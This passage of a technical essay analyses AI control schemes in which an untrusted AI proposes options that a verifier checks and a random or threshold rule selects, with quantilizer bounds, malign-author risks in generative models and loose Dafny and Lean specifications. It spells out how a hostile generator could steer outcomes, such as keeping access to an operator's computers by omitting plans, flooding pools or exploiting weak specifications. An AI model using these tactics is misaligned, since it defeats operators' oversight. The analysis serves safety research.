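# When an untrusted AI proposes the options: candidate generation before random or threshold selection

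## How options are proposed, verified and selected

Several proposals for using very capable AI safely break a decision into three steps. An AI system proposes options, which may be plans, programs, designs or control policies. A separate procedure checks each option and rejects those it cannot show to be safe. A selection rule then picks one of the remaining options, sometimes at random and sometimes by accepting any that is good enough. The hope is to get useful work out of a system whose motives people do not understand, because nothing it proposes takes effect without passing the check.

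The procedure is vulnerable because the proposing system determines which options get checked. If the system has aims of its own and can find options that both pass the check and serve those aims, it can propose only those, and choosing among them at random gives no protection.

The *generator* is the system that proposes options. It is *untrusted* when its aims are unknown and may be hostile. The *specification* is the formal statement of the conditions an option must meet to count as safe, and the *verifier* is the procedure that checks each proposed option against it. An option that passes is *admissible*. The *candidate pool* is the set of admissible options given to the selection rule, usually a tiny fraction of all admissible options. *Abstention* means returning no option when the conditions for a safe choice are not met.

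### From proposal to admissible option

The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) works out the checking part of this arrangement in detail. It defines "guaranteed safe AI" as a family of designs in which an AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee. Three components produce the guarantee: a specification, a verifier and a *world model*, which is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world.

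For example, an operator might want a plan for running an electricity grid tomorrow. The world model describes power stations, lines and demand, with the uncertainty in each, and predicts what would happen under a given plan. The specification might require that the chance of a long blackout stay below one in 100,000. The verifier then tries to prove that a proposed plan meets this limit, or at least to compute a sound upper bound on the chance that it does not. The verifier needs the world model because the operator cares about the plan's effects, which can't be checked from the plan alone.

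Any such proof holds only within the world model, which may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model errs with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that provably satisfies the specification in the model should satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a thousand, this lower bound falls to about 37% after a thousand steps.

The guarantees also vary widely in strength. The same paper ranks verifiers from level 0, which offers no quantitative guarantee, through various kinds of testing, to level 10, which gives a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read. It counts only levels 8 to 10 as strong. Its scale for specifications ends with one that nobody has, which would encode everything humans might want in every context.

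The scheme is attractive for untrusted systems because finding a proof is far harder than checking one. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking. Their framework therefore does not depend on how the generator was built or whether anyone can interpret it. Users must instead trust the specification, the world model and the checker.

When no option passes verification, the natural response is to abstain, but this is not always safe. A car on a motorway, for example, cannot just switch its controller off. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, therefore planned for a backup policy that performs worse but has stronger guarantees across more situations.

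The framework does not specify which option to use when several are admissible. In an earlier version of Dalrymple's plan, as Kolly and Segerie describe it in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, language models acting as "generators" supply rough ideas, reinforcement learning refines them into several policies, and a bargaining procedure chooses among the policies according to how well each serves the stakeholders. Random draws and thresholds are alternative selection rules that address a different concern.

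### Where the Safeguarded AI programme stands

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding an attempt to build this machinery. Dalrymple, who wrote the programme's original thesis as its director, described a "gatekeeper", a workflow that lets an autonomous system operate only within limits it has been proved to respect. Black-box AI would do the difficult search for proofs, and a simple checker would confirm them. The programme was meant to show this working in at least one valuable domain, such as balancing a power grid, and so help persuade governments and companies to run powerful AI only with such gatekeepers.

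The plan has since changed. ARIA stopped the machine-learning phase just before applications closed, and explained why in an interview published in November 2025 (ARIA, 2025). The programme's leaders thought they would probably fund no team, because they now expected many of the capabilities they had wanted to fund to arrive soon anyway. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann reports that £18 million moved from that phase into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow is less likely than before.

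Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple is now a technical advisor. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has £59 million in funding, of which £22 million goes to eight cybersecurity projects testing whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. The programme ends in late 2027.

ARIA is still building the verifier's side, but the gatekeeper now looks less likely in the near term. The new thesis still divides the labour between an AI that searches and a small, trusted checker. Ammann writes that the approach should work without blind trust in the AI, but lists as an open question how much it still depends on the AI being aligned and reliable.

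### Why not take the best admissible option?

If the specification covered everything people care about, the selection rule would hardly matter for safety. The operator could rank the admissible plans by a score such as cost savings and take the top one.

Specifications leave things out. "Harm" is hard to define formally, so designers use a proxy that is easier to measure. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy may track harm well in ordinary situations but stop tracking it once a system optimizes against the proxy. This is Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Stronger optimization requires a more accurate specification.

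*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects some well-known cases of specification gaming. An AI trained to score points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners drove in a small circle, repeatedly hitting the same boost, and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that evolved to move fast grew long legs and fell over. Others got free energy from errors in the physics simulator.

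None of these systems was hostile. They searched hard, and a hard search finds whatever the designer forgot to account for. The best-scoring plan among a few dozen ordinary ones is probably decent, but the best-scoring plan among a billion may well have reached such a high score by exploiting an omission.

One remedy is to search less hard at the last step. Dalrymple and colleagues build some of this into the specification, which they say should be possible to satisfy completely, to relieve the pressure to optimize. A plan either passes or fails, and passing by a wider margin doesn't make it preferable. Random draws and thresholds apply the same idea to the choice among plans that have passed.

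### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the best-known random selection rule, which MIRI's announcement *New paper* (2015) summarizes. The rule uses a *reference distribution*, D, over options, which people trust to contain few harmful ones. D might weight each action by how likely a human would be to take it. A *quantilizer* ranks the options by score, keeps the top fraction q of D, and draws at random from what remains, in proportion to D. With q = 0.1, it draws from the best tenth of what a human might do. With q = 1, it imitates D, and as q shrinks towards zero, it becomes a maximizer over the options that D can produce.

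The guarantee takes two lines to derive. Let c(a) ≥ 0 be the hidden cost of option a, the part of its harm that the score misses. Because the quantilizer discards everything outside a fraction q of D and scales up the rest, it makes no option more than 1/q times likelier than D does:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every option a.

Multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all options gives

expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under D.

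If sampling from the reference distribution D causes a certain accident one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes it at most one time in 10,000, regardless of what the score leaves out. This limit holds even if nobody knows what c is. A procedure's *density ratio*, written M, is the largest factor by which it makes any option more likely than D does. For a quantilizer, M is at most 1/q.

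Taylor also showed that no rule with the same worst-case protection gets a better expected score, and Carey restates the proof. If a rule makes some option M times likelier than D does, and the hidden cost falls entirely on that option, the expected cost is M times what it was under D. Since the worst-case bound already allows for a factor of M, the rule gets the best expected score by applying that factor to the highest-scoring options, as a quantilizer does.

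The guarantee holds only if costs cannot go far below zero or, in Carey's terms, if the part of the true reward that the score misses has an upper limit. If that part can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only pure imitation of D keeps a guarantee. MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason may be that a harm that needs the same unusual choice ten times in a row can become (1/q)^10 times as likely, which is ten billion times for q = 0.1.

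Carey also ran experiments on two simulated control tasks and a pinball video game, each with a flawed score. In all three, a reinforcement learner trained on the flawed score exploited its flaws and did badly by the true measure, while quantilizers did better. The results against plain imitation were weaker. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation on Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot has to move forward. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theorem applied. Carey points out that the trained systems only approximated a true quantilizer and had access only to samples from D. These small tests, with five training runs per method, support the modest claim that drawing from the top of a decent distribution is safer than maximizing a bad score. The distribution was decent here because it came from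 people playing the games themselves.

### Threshold selection

*Threshold selection*, or satisficing, accepts any option whose score reaches a fixed level. It takes less work than quantilizing because the search can stop at the first acceptable option and nobody has to specify a reference distribution, though someone does have to choose the level. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) analysed a quantilizing agent whose threshold is fixed in advance, and left open how an agent might adjust it from experience.

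The rule also doesn't specify which acceptable option is selected. MIRI gives the standard objection that a satisficer might build a maximizer, because maximizing is a very effective way to clear a threshold. A quantilizer can avoid this if handing the job to a maximizer is very unlikely under its reference distribution.

The threshold rule is exactly a quantilizer when it draws options independently from D and takes the first that reaches the threshold, with q equal to the share of D that does so. If one draw in a hundred is good enough, M is 100 and the quantilizer's guarantee holds. If the options come from somewhere else, the threshold guarantees only that the chosen option's score is high enough.

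### Where the options come from

Both rules were designed for options that come from a benign source. This assumption is explicit for the quantilizer, and MIRI stresses how strongly the method depends on the choice of reference distribution. The quantilizer's bound is a multiple of the harm already present in D, so it is useful only if D contains little harm. The bound also doesn't cover options from outside D. Carey's version of the theorem shows that a rule can do arbitrarily badly if it gives any probability to an option D never produces. The assumption is easier to miss with thresholds, because the rule doesn't specify where the options come from. Accepting the first good-enough plan is reasonable when the plans arrive in no particular order, but much less so when someone with an interest in the outcome decides which plan arrives first.

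A capable AI is useful for proposing options because good ones are often too rare to find otherwise. If only one in a billion plans from a trusted source is useful, someone has to sift through about a billion plans to find one, and a quantilizer selective enough to pick it out needs a q of about one in a billion, which makes the guarantee nearly useless. A capable generator goes more or less straight to the useful plans, which is also why its aims matter.

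Suppose, for example, that 2^20 (about a million) plans for some task are admissible. Of these, 2^10 (1,024) also serve an aim that the generator may have and the specification does not mention, such as leaving itself with access to the operator's computers. These 1,024 plans are the *hidden target*, T. The verifier passes them because they satisfy everything it checks.

A uniform draw from all the admissible plans lands in T with probability 1,024/1,048,576, or one in 1,024. The probability is the same if the generator first picks a smaller pool uniformly at random, say 100 plans, and the selection rule then draws one of those.

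Suppose the selection rule ranks all the plans by score and draws at random from the top sixteenth, which is 65,536 plans. In the worst case, every plan in T scores well enough to be kept, and the chance of drawing one of them rises to one in 64. That is sixteen times the chance with an honest source before ranking, the most the quantilizer bound allows. If the rule keeps only the top 1,024 plans, those could be exactly the plans in T, and the draw would be certain to come from T without violating the bound. Selecting too hard can therefore remove all the protection, even when the source is honest.

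A dishonest generator can raise the chance of selecting a plan in T without any ranking. If it can recognize the plans in T and fills a pool of 100 with only those plans, the chance rises from one in 1,024 to certainty, even if the draw from the pool is perfectly fair.

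## How a generator can decide the outcome before the draw

A hostile generator would not fully control the pool in most arrangements, because other sources may add candidates or the operator may review them. Even partial control can let it influence the outcome considerably, often with little sign that it has done so.

The examples below keep the invented figures of 2^20 admissible plans, a pool of 100, and a hidden target T that contains 1,024 of the admissible plans (one in 1,024).

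### Ways to shape a pool

A generator with full control can take all 100 candidates from T. Any plan the rule returns is then in T, whether the rule draws uniformly, ranks the candidates first or accepts the first plan above a threshold. A better source of randomness doesn't change this. Only abstaining would avoid returning a plan from T, but a rule that abstains when no plan passes won't abstain when all 100 have passed.

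An operator who knew T would notice immediately, because an honest source would produce such a pool with a probability of about (1/1,024)^100. But the operator doesn't know T, and under uniform sampling every list of 100 plans is equally improbable. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes the same difficulty with 30 coin flips, which may look random and still be exactly the string that some mind wanted. He argues that the hypothesis of a mind with a certain aim is justified only if it improves predictions. An operator could apply this test across many pools, but someone would first have to guess the aim.

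*Omission* takes much less control. Suppose the generator already has access to the operator's computers, and one admissible plan in 16 includes a routine password change that would lock it out. An honest generator's pool of 100 would contain about six such plans, and the draw would pick one of them with probability 1/16. The untrusted generator replaces them with plans that don't include the password change. Each of the other plans becomes only 16/15 times as likely as before, and an honest generator might well have proposed any of them.

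The effect on a single decision is small, but it accumulates over repeated decisions. If the operator chooses a new plan every day from honest pools, the generator keeps its access for 100 days with probability (15/16)^100, or about 0.16%. With the omissions, it is certain to keep its access. Inspecting every candidate over those 100 days would reveal nothing wrong with any of them.

*Flooding* works when the generator shares the pool with honest sources. Suppose an honest source and a hostile one submit 100 proposals each. The honest source tries to solve the operator's problem, and five of its plans pass the verifier. The hostile source writes its plans to pass, and all 100 do. Hostile plans then make up 100 of the 105 candidates, or 95%, though they were only half of the submissions. If only ten of every 100 submissions were hostile, hostile plans would still make up about 69% of those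 that pass.

A stricter verifier can increase the hostile share of the pool. If extra checks cut the number of honest plans that pass from five to one, and the hostile plans still pass, the hostile share rises to 99%. Extra checks help only if they reject a larger fraction of hostile plans than of honest ones. A cap on each source's share of the pool would limit flooding, provided the sources really are separate.

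If the rule ranks the candidates before drawing, the generator can also produce hostile candidates that score high, and then it needs only a few of them in the pool. If hostile candidates make up a share e of the pool and rank above all the others, a draw from the top fraction q picks one of them with probability min(1, e/q). With five such candidates among 100, a uniform draw from the whole pool picks one 5% of the time, a draw from the top ten picks one 50% of the time, and a draw from the top five always picks one.

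Some hostile plans might deserve their high scores. Others might exploit errors in the score, which gives an advantage to a source willing to do this. The ranking, meant to find the most useful plans, here multiplies the hostile source's influence by ten or more.

### A limit on the combined effect

These tactics all work by changing how often each option appears in the pool, so a single inequality can limit their effect. Let G(a) be the expected share of the pool that option a takes up, and let D(a) be its probability under the reference distribution, in this example a uniform draw from all admissible plans. If the generator's density ratio is M, then

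G(a) ≤ M × D(a) for every option a.

The selection rule then draws at random from the top fraction q of a pool of N candidates. It chooses among qN places, so each candidate has a chance of at most 1/(qN). Option a fills N × G(a) places on average. The probability Q(a) that the rule returns a is therefore at most N × G(a) × 1/(qN), which gives

Q(a) ≤ G(a)/q ≤ (M/q) × D(a).

For any hidden cost c(a) ≥ 0, it follows as before that

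expected cost under Q ≤ (M/q) × expected cost under D.

If the source samples faithfully from D, M is 1 and the bound is the ordinary quantilizer guarantee. The derivation doesn't assume that the candidates are independent, so the bound holds even if the generator plans the whole pool together, knowing the score and q in advance.

To limit the chance of landing in T, let c be 1 for plans in T and 0 for all others. The expected cost under D is then 1/1,024, and the chance of T is at most M/(1,024 × q):

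| Density ratio M | Uniform draw (q = 100%) | Top 10% | Top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 98% |
| 100 | 10% | 98% | no limit |
| 1,024 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

A hostile source can reach these limits. If it picks its five plans evenly from T, they make up 5% of the pool, which is 51.2 times T's share under D. Drawing from the top tenth multiplies this by ten, so the chance of drawing a plan from T is 50%, or 512 times the chance under D. The e/q formula also gives 50%.

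A generator that fills the pool evenly from T has an M of 1,024. At q = 10%, the bound on the chance of T is 10, which gives the operator no protection because a probability can't exceed 1. To keep the chance of T below 1%, the operator needs M/q to be no more than about ten. A uniform draw allows an M of up to about ten, but a draw from the top tenth allows only about one, so the generator would have to be almost perfectly honest.

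If D describes proposals before verification, the calculation must also include the verifier. When a share v of the submissions passes, each passing proposal's share of the pool grows by a factor of 1/v. In the flooding example, half of the 200 submissions are hostile and 105 pass, including all the hostile ones, so the hostile share rises to ½ × 200/105, or about 95%. A verifier that rejects nearly everything therefore greatly increases the share of any harmful proposals it misses.

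This still relies on D containing little harm. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) gives an intuitive reason to expect this when D comes from a human teacher. The teacher may forget to penalize some failures, but should remember the ones they often make, so any failure the score leaves out should be rare in the teacher's own behaviour. An untrusted generator undermines this reasoning because it can search for failures that people never commit and so never thought to exclude.

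### Measuring selection in bits

Because M and 1/q multiply, their logarithms add:

log2(M/q) = log2 M + log2(1/q).

Each bit of selection pressure doubles the largest factor by which the whole procedure can raise an option's probability. In the example, a generator that fills the pool from T adds 10 bits, and drawing from the top tenth adds another 3.3.

This is closely related to the measure Yudkowsky proposed for optimization in general. His measure ranks the possible outcomes by preference, finds the probability that a random selection would do at least as well as the outcome achieved, and takes the base-two logarithm of one over that probability. Getting the second best of eight equally likely outcomes takes two bits. For a generator that prefers plans in T to all others and ranks them equally, landing in T takes 10 bits. The generator and the selection rule must together supply at least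 10 bits to make T certain.

Bits measure how improbable the result was, regardless of the effort it took. One reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that the measure doesn't include the number of trials. This omission is serious for a candidate pool, because generation and selection need very different amounts of effort to produce the same number of bits. A rule that keeps the best candidate from an honest sample needs about a thousand samples for 10 bits and about a million for 20. A generator that understands the plans can write one in T directly, and a target a thousand times smaller may take little extra effort.

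The count also depends heavily on the choice of D. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post that compares several such measures, imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. They are equally easy to press, but the measure assigns them vastly different numbers of bits. The commenter concluded that finding the right default distribution is basically the whole problem. M also depends on this choice. If D is a distribution over random strings of text, any sensible plan is astronomically unlikely, so even an honest engineer has an enormous M, but if D is the distribution of plans that competent engineers usually write, the same person may add only a few bits.

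For the same reason, a large M is no evidence of bad intent. An honest generator that always returns the same 100 excellent plans makes each of them about 10,500 times as likely as a uniform draw would. That is 13.4 bits, more than for the hostile generator that samples evenly from T. M measures how much a generator can steer the outcome, and a useful generator needs some of that ability to find good plans.

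### What the bit count misses

A generator needs few bits to guarantee an outcome that is already common among the admissible plans. If half of those plans serve its aim, it needs only one bit. Avoiding the password changes took less than a tenth of a bit per decision, but about 9.3 bits over 100 decisions. An operator who allows a small number of bits per decision may therefore allow many in total.

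The amount of harm matters as well as its rarity. Suppose half the admissible plans would each cost the operator £1 million that the score misses. A generator needs one bit to guarantee such a plan, which raises the expected loss from £500,000 to £1 million. Suppose instead that one plan in 1,024 would cost £100 and the rest nothing. A generator needs 10 bits to guarantee that loss, which raises the expected loss from about 10 pence to £100. The M/q bound handles both cases correctly because it starts from the expected cost under D. The number of bits alone would make the second generator look far more dangerous.

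*Towards Measures of Optimisation* discusses the same weakness more generally. Yudkowsky's measure uses only the ranking of outcomes, so getting the second best of three counts the same whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. The post tries a version that accounts for how much better one outcome is than another by measuring every outcome relative to the worst. But someone could make the measured optimization as low as they liked by adding a terrible outcome with zero probability. The post ends without a measure that avoids such problems. A safety analysis doesn't need one if it keeps the harms in their own units, as the cost bound does.

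The cost bound counts only harms. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Suppose typical human plans do £1 million of unforeseen good half the time and £1 million of unforeseen damage the other half. They break even on average, but their expected cost under D is £500,000. The bound allows the procedure to multiply this cost by up to M/q, and nothing guarantees that the good will increase too.

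### Whether a higher threshold helps

With threshold selection, the effect of a stricter rule depends on who can satisfy it. Let hostile plans make up a share e of the pool, and suppose that a fraction h of them and a fraction g of the honest plans reach the threshold. Among the acceptable plans, the hostile share is

e × h / (e × h + (1 − e) × g).

Suppose 5% of the candidate plans are hostile, and half of the hostile plans and half of the honest ones reach a low threshold. A plan drawn at random from those that pass then has a 5% chance of being hostile. If the operator raises the threshold to a level that only 1% of the honest plans but still half of the hostile ones reach, that chance rises to about 72%. If instead 10% of the honest plans and 1% of the hostile ones reach the higher threshold, it falls to about 0.5%.

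Either result is plausible. Plans in T must also serve a second aim, so the best of them can't score higher than the best admissible plan overall, and hiding something in a plan may take time or money. Both points favour a high threshold. But good plans have to be found, and a capable hostile generator may find excellent ones in T while weaker honest sources find only ordinary ones. In that case, raising the threshold mostly removes the honest sources' plans.

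If one untrusted generator supplies every candidate, the threshold only sets the minimum a plan must save. Suppose the best plan in T saves 8% of the operator's costs. A threshold of 9% forces the generator to offer a plan outside T or let the rule abstain. If the threshold is 7%, the generator can choose any plan in T that saves at least that much. Without knowing T, the operator can't tell which case a threshold falls into, and one set too high may rule out every possible plan.

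If the rule stops at the first acceptable plan, the generator only has to put one acceptable plan from T first to decide the outcome. Shuffling the candidates removes this particular advantage.

### When the reference distribution is a learned model

Nobody can write down the distribution of plans that sensible people would propose, so an obvious substitute is a generative model trained on human writing. The earliest discussions of hostile candidates in a quantilizer's pool arose from this idea.

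*Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) describes how to build a quantilizer. The operator prompts a language model with a text in which a good person explains how they intend to do a task, samples about 1/q continuations, and keeps the highest-scoring one. With a single sample, the result is about what a random good person would do, which probably won't include taking over the world or solving quantum chemistry.

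With more samples, the winning text comes from less likely authors. It might be what a real biologist would write on their best day, or the work of a biologist more capable than any now alive. Eventually it might be the work of a deceptive AI posing as a capable and well-meaning biologist. This can happen even if the language model has no aims of its own. The model gives some small probability e to a malign author, and the ranking raises that author's share towards e/q.

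Jermyn concludes that quantilizing adds little to the underlying model, since whatever makes it more powerful also makes it more dangerous. Quantilizing also takes a lot of compute, because the number of samples grows exponentially with the bits gained, and a bigger model may achieve the same improvement with less compute.

A commenter on the post disputed the standard of comparison, saying that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems that aren't generative models, in cases where the training distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. The commenter expected the safety of the training distribution to matter more than the trade-off between filtering and safety. In terms of the bound, the claim is that the expected cost under D matters more than 1/q. This seems right for mild selection, but once q is small compared with e, even a rare hostile author dominates the result.

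Another commenter suggested feeding the model's outputs back into it as training data, so that its standard for a good result gradually rises. The operator would then never have to ask for results far better than those in its training data. Jermyn allowed that gradual improvement might avoid a sudden switch from human-like authors to a deceptive AI, but thought a continuous path from one to the other was entirely plausible. The bits also accumulate along such a path. If each round retrains the model on the better half of its own outputs, ten rounds can make an option up to 1,024 times as likely as it was at the start.

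*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) extends the argument beyond quantilizers to a model that only predicts what text would appear in the world under some condition, such as the publication of a full solution to a hard research problem. If human researchers are very unlikely to meet the condition, the model may assign a higher probability to a malign AI having written the text to manipulate its readers. Such an AI could arrange to meet almost any condition the operator sets.

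The threshold formula covers this case, with h close to 1. Suppose the model assigns a probability of one in 10,000 to a malign superintelligence having written the text, and human researchers would meet the condition one time in a million. If the text meets the condition, the probability that its author is malign is about 99%. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with chess. An exceptionally strong game in 1990 almost certainly came from exceptional human players, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a computer.

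Their only direct evidence is an anecdote. They had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, write an article about the future of AI, and it ended the article with a line crediting an AI writer. When they asked for the author at the beginning instead, the model gave a human name. They also caution that fine-tuning may have biased the model towards describing itself as an AI. The argument explains how demanding requests could become dangerous, but neither they nor Jermyn measured e for any model, so it doesn't establish how demanding a request must be before that happens.

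The formula leaves two ways to reduce the risk, and Hubinger and colleagues explore both. One is to try to lower e by asking about worlds where powerful AI is less likely, for instance because a disaster has destroyed computer chip factories. But the model may already give some probability to a malign superintelligence existing today, and if that superintelligence could fake any observation, no such condition would rule it out. Each condition is also improbable in itself, so adding more can make the malign explanation relatively more likely.

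The operator could instead ask for less, by listing requests from modest to ambitious, measuring how much the output improves along the list, and stopping where it no longer does. Asking for more than the model can deliver adds risk without any benefit. Hubinger and colleagues mention decision transformers as a possible tool for this. These models predict an output's reward before producing the output, so a user can request a particular level of reward instead of the highest one. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as using the model as a quantilizer. This approach avoids drawing 1/q samples, but a careless user can just as easily request a reward far above anything in the training data.

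Splitting a large request into many modest ones creates its own risk. If each sample independently has a probability p of coming from a deceptive author, an operator can expect to encounter one after about 1/p samples. With p at one in 1,024, a pool of 100 contains such a sample about 9% of the time, and ranking the pool may bring it to the top. The number of samples matters less if the model already assigns a probability near 0 or 1 to such authors existing, because then either nearly all the samples are safe or nearly all are hostile, and the operator doesn't know which.

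Developers can also shift a model towards high-scoring outputs by fine-tuning it with reinforcement learning. They often add a penalty on the *KL divergence* from the original model, which is the average number of bits by which the new model raises the probability of its own outputs. Hubinger and colleagues cite a theoretical result that fine-tuning with this penalty amounts to a Bayesian update of the original model, and they favour the penalty because it discourages unlimited maximization of a flawed score. However, a penalty on an average is a weaker safeguard than a limit on M. Suppose a generator imitates D except that it returns a plan from T 10% of the time. Its KL divergence from D is only about half a bit, but it makes every plan in T about 102 times as likely, an increase of 6.7 bits.

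Hubinger and colleagues also briefly considered accepting that a malign author may have written the output and requiring it to be a machine-checkable proof. They doubted this would work because they knew how to verify almost none of the outputs they wanted from a powerful AI, and they expected any checker to have weaknesses, especially if people ever read what it approved. For most of their analysis, they therefore assumed that looking at such an output is always fatal. This worst-case assumption is too pessimistic for a design in which only a small checker reads the output and a machine carries out the approved plan.

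All of this assumes that the model is a predictor, so that e reflects its honest estimate of who might have written the text. A model that only appears to predict could put anything in the pool, and the operator would have no reason to believe that M is small. Hubinger and colleagues point out that knowing developers trained a model to predict doesn't by itself limit what it will do in unfamiliar situations. Comparing the model's predictions with real events may not help much when the request concerns an imaginary world, because there are no real events to compare them with. Even where checks are possible, the model can still give a dishonest answer on the one output that matters, since that output may go unchecked.

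## What verification leaves open, and how AI generators use that freedom

A generator can shape a pool only if the admissible options differ in ways that affect its goals and that the specification doesn't cover. How much they differ depends on what the operator asked for. If the operator only wants to know whether a theorem is true, any valid proof is enough, but a plan or program can pass every check and still have unwelcome side effects, act at a bad time or give somebody influence later.

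### Why proofs leave little room

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof while working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It is 17 million lines long and, as McBurnett notes in *After the heroes* (2026), no human has read it through.

Accepting the result did not require trusting Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check matters because a dishonest author could otherwise add the desired result as an axiom. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*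 (2026), several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, also accepted the proof.

If an untrusted generator had filled a pool with 100 proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, all chosen for some purpose of its own, any draw would still have returned a proof of the hypothesis.

The specification requires a proof to be correct but not clear, so its clarity depends on the generator. The choice of proof would matter to anyone who wanted to know more than whether the theorem is true. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true", and Terence Tao, who distinguishes a theorem's "right proof" from its first one.

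A proof file is also software, so it can affect the computer that opens it. The Lean and Mathlib communities dealt with this by exporting the proof as inert data and running the checkers on that, out of reach of any malicious code in the source files. More generally, if the operator can strip an option down to the part that the specification covers, the generator loses whatever freedom it had in the rest. This works well for proofs because the operator needs only a small part of the file. The operator can't strip the side effects from a plan for running a power grid, because the plan works through them.

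### Who writes the statement

All this assumes that the computer checked the right statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to interpreting such proofs, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that a^n + b^n never equals c^n when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so the statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles it without error, because it is a valid definition of a false statement.

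That mistake would do no harm, since nobody could prove the result. A mistake that makes the statement easier than intended is more dangerous. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of which came with Lean code that the Xena post discusses. For about 38 of the 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but an operator who checked only that the code compiled would have accepted the corollary in place of the conjecture.

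The statement of the Riemann hypothesis came from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had already examined it. Other statements take far more reading to check. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, and the definitions needed to understand the result ran to about 5,600 lines in an AI-generated library. The Xena post calls the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that those definitions are right. This is sensible when the generator is honest, because wrong definitions would probably have made the theorem false. The evidence is much weaker if a hostile generator wrote both the definitions and the proof, since it could choose definitions that make the theorem provable.

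The checker itself could also have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in 2026 of bugs found in Lean's core checker and its alternatives, and a worry that AI systems might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner, who wrote one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, calls that worry theoretical, having seen no AI system try this without being asked. Breitner's checker now has a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a false proof.

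### Programs that pass with the wrong answer

Programs usually need a more detailed specification. In the programming language Dafny, for example, it consists of a *precondition*, which defines the inputs the program must handle, and a *postcondition*, which defines what must be true of the output. Dafny's verifier tries to prove that the program meets the postcondition on every input that satisfies the precondition.

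In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) measured how much freedom such specifications leave. They call a specification *strong* if its postcondition allows exactly one output for every permitted input, and *weak* if it allows more than one for some input.

A specification that may look nearly complete can still allow many different behaviours. Suppose a specification leaves two possible outputs on each of 20 inputs and fixes the rest. It allows 2^20 behaviours, about a million. If the generator's aim requires a particular output on ten of those inputs, 2^10 behaviours serve it, or one in 1,024. This is the same proportion as in the earlier examples of a hidden target.

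Many real specifications are much looser than that. One program in the study calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance. Its postcondition requires only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returns 0 also passes verification, even though the original program returns 462 for a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1.

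To find weak specifications, which allow different outputs for the same input, Silva and colleagues made small changes to each program, kept the altered versions that still met the original specification, and ran them on sample inputs to see whether any output changed. To show that a specification was strong, they used Dafny to prove that it allows at most one output for each input. Of 3,910 verified programs, 3,323 (85%) had weak specifications.

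That headline figure overstates the problem, because most of the programs came from a benchmark whose makers had asked a language model for one strong and one weak specification per task. The specifications meant to be strong are more informative, and 252 of the 359 in the benchmark's single-program files (70%) turned out to be weak. Human annotators did better than the language model when they judged each specification in a second benchmark, where 19 of the 185 they considered strong were weak.

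The crudest change, which replaced the whole program with one that just returned default values such as zero, exposed about 69% of the 431 weak specifications in one sample. A generator would need no ingenuity to exploit these specifications, because they accept a program that does none of the required work.

Some weak specifications are harmless, since a task may have several right answers. A strong specification can also require the wrong answer, as one did in the human-labelled benchmark. These were small benchmark exercises, but larger systems have similar gaps. Silva and colleagues cite IronFleet, a verified system for coordinating several computers. Its specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once. Other researchers switched off the code that removed duplicate requests, and the system still passed verification.

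### Verification that hardly constrains the program

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) examined AI-written programs in the form a user would get. They reproduced an existing method in which a language model, here Claude Opus 4.7, writes a solution in Dafny, the verifier checks it and a compiler turns it into Python. They collected ten attempts at each of the 164 simple programming problems in HumanEval, and the verifier accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 attempts.

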